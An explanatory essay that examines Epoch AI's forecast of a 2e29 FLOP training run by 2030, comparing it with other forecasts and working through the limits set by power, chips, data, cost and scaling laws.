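# Forecasting an AI leap beyond GPT-4 by 2030, and tracking it with FrontierMath and other benchmarks

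## The forecast and what it compares

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and can then answer questions, translate, summarise or write code. The company OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Each took far more computation to train than the one before and performed much better. Forecasters have since tried to work out whether and when another advance of that size will come. In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, published one of the most detailed forecasts, which looks ahead to 2030.

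The forecast starts from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) and write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude. An H100, the leading Nvidia chip for AI in 2024, performs about 1e15 operations a second at the numerical precision then common in training. At full speed, a single H100 would need more than 600 years to perform 2e25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips at once to finish in months.

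A model also uses computation after training, every time it answers a question. This *inference compute* grows when the model reasons for longer. *Reasoning models* use a great deal of it because developers train them to work through a problem at length before replying, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, appeared only weeks after Epoch AI's forecast. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, the same chips can do ten times as much. Forecasters account for this with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some fixed date. To measure what models can do with this computation, researchers compare them on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule.

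### What Epoch AI claimed

Epoch AI's central claim is that training a model with 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" by 2030. It put GPT-2 at about 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2e25, so a 2e29 model would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest training runs of mid-2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, which gives 2e29. Epoch AI then asked whether shortages of electricity, chips or data, or delays inside the computation itself, would break this trend before 2030, and concluded that they probably would not.

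"Likely" here describes what a developer could do. Epoch AI expected the chip cluster needed to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It considered it at least plausible that somebody would spend that much, but left a proper analysis of investment decisions out of scope. The feasibility claim could therefore still be right even if nobody has trained a model at 2e29 FLOP by 2030.

The claim about capability is weaker and conditional. Epoch AI wrote that if this scaling is pursued, "we might see" advances "as drastic as the difference between" GPT-2's "rudimentary text generation" and GPT-4's "sophisticated problem-solving abilities". It gave no probability for such advances and named no test that would settle whether they had occurred. It inferred them from past progress, attributing a significant portion of recent improvement to growth in compute, and probably most of the improvement from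 pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a footnote, Epoch AI acknowledged that compute's share is less clear when *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, is also counted.

Even the factor of 10,000 is an outside estimate. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Epoch AI's public estimates to put the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024).

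The choice of starting model matters even more. In its conclusion, Epoch AI restated the comparison more loosely, referring to advances as major as those "since the beginning of the decade". GPT-2 was still OpenAI's latest model in January 2020, but GPT-3 followed within months, and GPT-4 used only about 30 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. The forecast should be judged against the earlier wording, which names both models.

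### What GPT-2 and GPT-4 could do

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, including summarising news articles. On a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Its summaries also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

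GPT-2 answered 4.1% of short factual questions correctly. It named California as the largest US state by land area, and when asked which state forms Montana's western boundary, it answered Montana. In translation from French to English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that had also learned without translated examples scored 33.5. GPT-2 did write coherent paragraphs, including a news story about talking unicorns, and it beat earlier systems at predicting text on seven of eight datasets. But Radford and colleagues judged its performance on tasks like question answering and translation "still far from use-able" in practice.

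Four years later, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. The company reported that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, the qualifying exam for lawyers, which placed it around the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, its immediate predecessor, scored around the 10th. GPT-4 also answered 86.4% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark across 57 academic and professional subjects, and wrote working code for 67.0% of the small Python problems in HumanEval. It could also explain, panel by panel, why pictures of a bulky old monitor plug attached to a smartphone were funny.

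GPT-4's results were uneven. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode. OpenAI estimated that it scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils in tenth grade and below. OpenAI described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

The bar exam result has also drawn criticism. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a 2023 re-analysis by Martinez placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July. Compared with qualified attorneys, it ranked at the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the written parts. GPT-4 was still vastly better than GPT-2, which could barely outdo random sentences at summarising, but the measured size of the leap depends on the exam and the people GPT-4 is compared with.

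### Three meanings of a similar leap

A second leap "like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4" could mean the same multiple of training compute, which would be 10,000 times GPT-4's, or 2e29 FLOP. This is the easiest definition to state. Outsiders can check it approximately, though they have to estimate the compute when a developer doesn't disclose it. A model trained with that much compute could still disappoint all its users.

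A leap of the same size could also mean the same gain on tests. That gain is hard to define because the main results for GPT-2 and GPT-4 have no benchmark in common. Researchers scored GPT-2 on summaries, translations and trivia, and GPT-4 on exams and newer benchmarks, so there is no single number for a later model to match. Percentage scores also have a ceiling. In the smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the MMLU score rose by 16.4 points, from 70.0% to 86.4%. Only 13.6 points remain, so no later model can repeat that gain on the same test.

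The third meaning is the same gain in useful work, measured by how much more a person could hand over to the system and get back in usable form. Most readers will take this meaning from a phrase like "sophisticated problem-solving abilities", and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

The three can change separately, even within a single model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has a set of tasks that require a model to use software tools over many steps. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 completed 5% of them straight from pre-training, and that the version OpenAI released after post-training completed 20%. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and surrounding software had raised the figure to nearly 40%.

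The pre-trained model was the same throughout, so by the first meaning almost nothing had changed, but the success rate on METR's tasks had grown about eightfold. Exam questions would not have shown most of this improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, which quadrupled its score on METR's tasks. Somebody who wanted multi-step jobs done would have noticed the improvement, but also that the best version still failed at more than half of them.

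### Forecasts with earlier dates

Aschenbrenner published his forecast two months before Epoch AI's, and it was bolder in nearly every respect. He expected about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by the end of 2027, with a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and he expected this to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for using post-training, tools and longer thinking to bring out abilities a model already has. He argued that together these could well lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

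Aschenbrenner described the first jump in human terms, from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and treated the second as another of the same size. A critic writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed this comparison as the first "leap of faith" in his argument. The objection has force because GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but scored near the bottom in a school mathematics contest. That combination would be very unusual in a student, and it is hard to measure on a chart how far such a model is from a research engineer. Aschenbrenner himself called the analogy "highly imperfect", but his forecast of where the next jump leads depends on it.

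Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote *The case for AGI by 2030* in 2025, when the first reasoning models were already out. He projected about 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028, and expected much of the gain to come from reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agents (models that carry out long chains of actions with tools). He extended recent trends to predict systems that could finish projects of several weeks by 2028. Despite the title, he considered AI with transformative effects by around 2030 and a marked slowdown about equally likely.

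The three forecasts hardly differ on physical computation. At Epoch AI's growth rate of fourfold a year, training compute would increase about 250-fold in four years, and Aschenbrenner expected a 100- to 1,000-fold increase over the same span. Todd projected about 2e28 FLOP for 2028, which would reach Epoch AI's figure by 2030 at the same pace. Aschenbrenner and Todd arrive at earlier dates because they add the effects of better algorithms and of everything done to a model after pre-training. Epoch AI said that a large advance might follow, while Aschenbrenner and Todd went further and tried to say which jobs it would reach.

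### From compute to real work

Judging any of these forecasts starts with estimating how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data will permit, and how large a run developers are preparing. To predict changes that users would notice, the forecaster has to convert that compute, measured in FLOP, into expected capability, allowing for better algorithms and inference compute. The forecaster then needs tests that leave room for today's models to improve. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that appeared in late 2024, was an attempt to provide such a test.

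Forecasters can extrapolate test scores and later check their predictions against the results. Comparing the new gain with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also requires a common scale that links old tests to new ones, because GPT-2 would score zero on the hard tests and current models score nearly full marks on the easy ones. The last check is whether a model can finish real jobs that people want done.

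## How much training compute could be available by 2030

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The simplest projection assumes constant yearly growth, so the time required is the logarithm of 10,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At fivefold growth a year, the first run of that size would finish after 5.7 years, in late 2028. Fourfold growth would take 6.6 years, until late 2029. Threefold growth would take 8.4 years, until mid-2031, which is too late even if "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

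Epoch AI's forecast put past growth in training compute at fourfold a year. By September 2026 it had raised its estimate for frontier language models to roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extrapolation alone would therefore favour 2028 or 2029. But each further step takes more chips, electricity and money than the one before, so the trend can continue only while the supply of all three keeps growing.

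### Four limits on a training run

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered four possible bottlenecks. For each, it estimated the supply available in 2030, how much of that supply one developer could devote to a single training run, and how many operations that run could then perform. It assumed that runs last two to nine months and that one developer can obtain about 10% to 40% of the existing supply of power or chips.

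The results below give power in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) and chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into for training.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
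| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum delays on current types of network | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI's power estimate starts with the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would take this to about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI subtracted 60 GW for ordinary computing, such as websites and cloud storage, which leaves 30 GW for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run, giving the run about 8 GW. The 30 GW is the difference between two larger forecasts, so it is sensitive to both. If total capacity reached 100 GW instead of 90, AI would have a third more.

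A training run that draws 8 GW would probably have to be spread over several sites. This is possible because the chips process data in batches and need to exchange results only after each batch. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. Epoch AI calculated that the fibre links between sites could carry enough traffic for runs of at least 3e29 FLOP, so it expected electricity to run short before bandwidth.

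A 2e29 FLOP training run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins that memory to the processor. Silicon wafers were less of a constraint, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a 9e29 FLOP run.

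The data limit follows from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per model parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is about 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of roughly 8e28 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run would need about 800 trillion tokens. Text alone would fall short unless developers trained on the same text several times, but Epoch AI expected images and video to roughly triple the supply.

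Latency is a limit on speed that extra chips can't remove. Each layer of a model has to wait for the previous one, so every batch takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of waits, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. The lowest estimate for this limit is still fifteen times the target, so latency hardly matters before 2030.

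Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short first and chips second. It deliberately made its power estimate cautious by assuming that power capacity would not grow beyond existing forecasts from utilities and independent analysts.

### Why 5,000 times the compute needs 200 times the power

Epoch AI's power calculation is based on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. One H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. With the same type of chip and the same training time, it would need 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a tenth of US generating capacity.

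Three changes would reduce the power needed. Chips had been becoming 28% more energy-efficient each year, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Meta had trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expected developers to switch to 8-bit numbers, which would halve the energy per operation. It also expected training runs to keep getting 20% longer each year until they lasted three times as long, spreading the same work over more days. Together, these give a 24-fold reduction (4 × 2 × 3). Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives just over 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6.

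The switch to 8-bit numbers now looks like a safe assumption. The factor of three for longer runs is much less certain, because a developer who trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms. If a run in 2030 still lasted 72 days, the saving would be eightfold and the run would need about 17 GW. That is well above the 8 GW that Epoch AI expected one company to gather, but still within its range for several sites.

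### What changed in "AI in 2030"

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind, which itself develops some of the largest models, commissioned the report, but the opening page carries a notice that the conclusions are the authors' own. The report extended the trend from a later starting point and predicted that the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025.

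Fourfold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 1,000 over five years, but the result depends on the baseline. The 2025 projection gives about 1e29 FLOP for 2030, which is 1,000 times 1e26. The largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by the time of that projection used about 5e26 FLOP, and 1,000 times that is 5e29. The projection is best read as 1e29 FLOP or somewhat more, which is close to the earlier forecast and no more ambitious.

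Epoch AI had become less optimistic about electricity. It now saw signs that training runs had settled at about two months, and expected further growth to come from more and better chips. It projected that the largest runs in 2030 would need about 10 GW, but acknowledged that anything beyond the low gigawatts might not be logistically possible by then.

Data, by contrast, came to look like less of a constraint. In 2024 Epoch AI left synthetic data (text generated by models for training) out of its estimates because the evidence on it was thin. A year later there was some evidence from reasoning models. By one estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions of tokens while training on them. Epoch AI thought that developers might use up public human-written text before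 2027, but no longer expected this to stop them. Training on synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it was still unclear how far the method extends to other subjects.

The main addition was an analysis of whether developers could afford the clusters. Epoch AI projected that the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Each model would cost far less, in the billions, because the same chips would go on to train other models and serve customers. The leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. If it kept tripling, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to make the clusters look affordable.

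Epoch AI supported this with a rough model of the economy, in which AI that doubled output on half of all remote work would raise GDP by 7% to 10%. It admitted that companies have rarely adopted a technology that quickly. Its argument doesn't strictly depend on fast adoption, because investors could pay for the clusters if they expect later gains. Investment is the least predictable part of the projection because it depends on what investors believe about models that don't exist yet.

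### Training runs since the forecast

In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, so training compute grew about fourfold a year between the two models.

Training compute then had to grow another 400-fold to reach 2e29 FLOP. Doing so in the five and a half years from Grok 4 to the end of 2030 requires about threefold growth a year, which is slower than the trend. But the required rate rises with every year in which nobody trains a larger model. If the record were still 5e26 FLOP at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year over the remaining four years.

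The record for training compute has probably been broken already, but the companies that could confirm this keep their figures private. Epoch AI has not published an estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, and the estimates that exist are informal. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 1e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes 300 MW of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, which works out to 1.3e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, uses the same 1.3e27 for 2026 and projects 2e28 for 2028.

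If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4, it passes 1.3e27 FLOP in March 2026, so if these guesses are right, the largest models are on the trend of the 2024 forecast. But the guesses assume levels of power use and training time that no developer has confirmed, and doubling either one doubles the compute estimate.

Even official-looking compute figures can be unreliable. Epoch AI says it infers a language model's training compute from benchmark scores when the developer discloses too little. These estimates are reasonable for a rough count of large models, but using them as evidence that compute determines benchmark scores would be circular.

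Not every flagship model has followed the trend. GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern of its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but OpenAI trained it with less.

### Data centres, chips and spending in 2026

Data centres are easier to observe than training runs because satellites can photograph them and builders need permits. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a New Carlisle site that Amazon operates for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that had led in September, was second at 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

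These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6 GW from the power calculation. The ranking counts *IT power*, the capacity for computing hardware alone, while the 1,700 watts per chip in the Llama calculation include cooling and other overheads. To convert IT power to total power, Epoch AI multiplies it by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. This puts New Carlisle's total at about 1.24 GW. Reaching 6 GW by the end of 2030 would require growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year from there. Skipping the conversion barely changes that rate, and its effect is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, since Epoch AI expects one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

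Construction plans are ahead of that pace until 2028, but none extend beyond it. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total. That is less than half the power a 2e29 FLOP run would need. To do such a run by 2030, a developer would need a much larger campus or several sites linked together.

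In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) reaches a similar answer without starting from electricity supply. Lee expected the Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5e27 FLOP a month, or 4e28 over nine months, a fifth of the target. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic, and switching to 8-bit would roughly halve the gap. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a single site could manage a 2e29 run during 2029, though no announced site is large enough.

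A developer also needs capacity for everything else it does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. About half of its computing in 2025 served customers, and the other half went to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI put a quarter of its fleet into one run, a 6 GW run would require a 24 GW fleet. To reach that size, the fleet would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year from 2025 to 2030, compared with roughly threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

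Chip production has so far grown within the range Epoch AI projected in 2024. Epoch assumed that output would rise by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which implies that the computing power of new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold a year. Memory and packaging have therefore not held production below the projected range, although demand may well have outpaced production.

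Costs are also close to the projection. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the completed Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion for about 1.5 GW of IT power, or $38 billion per gigawatt. A site with 6 GW of total power has about 5 GW for computing if its overheads are low, and would cost about $190 billion at that price. OpenAI has committed to spending some $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is roughly three times its 2025 budget and about a quarter of the cost of such a site.

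### The case for a slowdown

The strongest reason to doubt the projection is that spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. The price of the hardware in a leading cluster has been rising 1.9-fold a year. If a cluster costs close to 1% of US GDP in 2030, at that rate one would cost all of GDP about seven years later. The trend therefore has to break some time in the 2030s, and the projection would be too high if it broke a few years earlier.

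Training compute would grow little without the extra money. On the fourfold trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about 4e27 FLOP. If developers then froze their budgets, only better chips would add compute, and these have raised performance per dollar about 1.3 times each year. Four years of such gains would bring the largest run to about 1.1e28 FLOP in 2030, around a twentieth of the target.

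Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth may be nearly exhausted. Epoch AI warned that if runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027. Without that third, measured in orders of magnitude, growth would fall from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year. A developer that stayed on trend until the end of 2027 and then slowed to that rate would reach 2e29 FLOP only in the autumn of 2030.

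Chip supply also limits training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, and that the total was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and runs stayed the same length, a single run would need more than all the world's AI chips by 2030. With fourfold growth, it would need about 40% of them. The fivefold trend of recent years therefore can't last until the end of the decade unless chip production grows much faster.

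Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres. A new transmission line in the United States takes about ten years, and new power stations recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Large transformers can take two years. Extra spending only partly shortens these delays, because permits and local politics cause many of them.

Opposition to data centres became more visible in late 2026. Belgian authorities stopped work on a nearly finished Google data centre after it lost its permit (Linford 2026, *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*). Earlier in November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large US technology companies, had lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres, according to a headline in Linford (2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). Lower share prices make new projects harder to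 finance, and the plans for 2029 and 2030 depend on financing that companies haven't yet raised.

Developers might also slow down by choice. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a second essay in favour of pacing frontier development. OpenAI proposed monitoring the pace by measuring how well its models predict text. On the fourfold trend, the 2e29 run comes about fourteen months before the end of 2030, so a pause of a few months would not change the forecast. An agreement that delayed the largest runs by two years would make it wrong.

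### How far the objections reach

Most of these objections rule out fivefold growth, and several rule out fourfold. Reaching the target from Grok 4 requires about threefold growth. At that rate, one run would occupy a little under 10% of the world's AI chips in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together probably used less than half. They can increase their share for some years by renting chips now used for other work.

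Revenue has also kept up so far. Zvi's *AI #190* reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. If that tripled once more, Anthropic alone would take in about $200 billion a year, well before the date by which Epoch AI's projection needed the whole industry to earn hundreds of billions. The company's stock market filing, as described in Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, shows an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter and $134 billion in cash. These results don't prove that a $200 billion cluster would pay for itself, but they weaken the claim that the money has to run out before 2030, because actual revenue now partly supports the projected spending.

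Developers can partly avoid grid delays by building private power stations. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, and Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. Many developers in a hurry seem willing to pay that. The largest proposals in Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) are campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid supply. Proposals are easy to make, though, and gas plants still need turbines, pipelines and permits.

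It is harder to tell from public evidence whether developers will have enough data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 2e28 FLOP for 2028 but warns that such a model would have less than a quarter of the data it could use. Developers could still reach that figure by training on repeated or synthetic text, but they would gain less from the compute than the trend suggests.

It still looks more likely than not that the physical capacity for a 2e29 run will exist by the end of 2030, and the fourfold trend leaves a margin of about a year. It is less likely that a developer will use that capacity for one run, given how much it can earn by serving customers and learn from smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimated that large additions to the power supply take three to five years from the decision to build. A developer that wants 6 GW in 2030 would therefore have to commit to it by about the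 end of 2027. Satellite images and building permits should show within a year or two after that whether any developer has done so.

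## What more compute buys

Researchers use *scaling laws* to estimate how much better a model trained with 2e29 FLOP would be. These are formulas that they fit to finished training runs and then extend to larger ones. The formulas predict a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way.

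### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of compute can remove. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

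The last two terms make up the *reducible loss*. Compute grows with N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. With the best split, both terms are inversely proportional to compute raised to the power ab/(a + b), which is 0.154 for these exponents. Since 10,000^0.154 is about 4.1, a model with 10,000 times the compute has about a quarter of the reducible loss.

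The table below applies the formula to ideally balanced models with the compute of GPT-2, GPT-4 and a 2e29 FLOP run. OpenAI balanced the real models differently and used different text, so their actual losses differ. The last column converts the total loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
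|---|---|---|---|
| 2e21 FLOP (GPT-2) | 0.57 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 2e25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 0.14 | 1.83 | 16% |
| 2e29 FLOP | 0.03 | 1.72 | 18% |

The total loss falls by 0.43 between GPT-2's compute and GPT-4's, but by only 0.11 between GPT-4's compute and 2e29 FLOP, although the reducible loss shrinks fourfold both times. The next leap would be as large as the last one if capability depends on the proportional drop in reducible loss, but a quarter of the size if it depends on the absolute drop, and the formula doesn't determine which. A small average improvement could still matter a great deal if it falls mostly on the few tokens that are hard to predict, such as the result of a long calculation.

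The fitted numbers are uncertain too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from one of the original charts, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original fit implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their advice. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are consistent with the ratio of 20. They also imply that 10,000 times the compute cuts the reducible loss about fivefold instead of fourfold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found the advice on balancing parameters and tokens to be robust.

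A bigger problem is how far the formula is being extrapolated. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5e22 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run is four million times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues already saw the curve of best losses bend slightly as models grew, but left this out of the formula.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some developers deliberately train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheap to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the formula's optimum for the same training compute.

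### From loss to tasks

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection, including mathematics, and its average score on MMLU was more than seven points higher.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in some subjects and worse in others. It scored 67.2% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49.4%, but only 32% in college mathematics, where Gopher had scored 37%. It also did worse in formal logic and econometrics. Some of these drops may be chance, because a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark. Still, a forecaster who knew that Chinchilla had a lower loss on mathematical text would have wrongly expected it to score higher in college mathematics.

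*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Some abilities are *emergent*, meaning that small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly succeed. A few tasks show *inverse scaling*, where larger models do worse. Neither pattern can be predicted from a smoothly falling loss curve.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* avoids part of this problem by comparing compute directly with task scores. Once models begin to make progress on a benchmark, more compute usually improves their scores predictably. Before that, while they are still guessing, it is hard to tell how much more compute they need. Even on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions on which models had long been improving, training compute accounted for less than half of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.45). The rest presumably reflects differences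 in data, algorithms and post-training.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this pair of models to calculate that algorithms improved two- to fivefold a year.

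Other estimates cover a wider range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three each year, halving about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more estimates, factors of three and four a year, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei.

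Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold rate of algorithmic progress. They placed models on a common capability scale calculated from 38 benchmarks, then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share a training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability compute alone adds. Ho and colleagues attributed any further gains by the leading models to algorithms. The first two generations gave rates of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and they could not explain why. Their full range was from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

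*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate, but it measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing result. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Developers who are catching up can learn from published methods or train on the output of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. Nobody can use this shortcut to build the first model at a new level, so MIRI's figure is better for predicting how soon developers will match a result with far less compute than for projecting the frontier.

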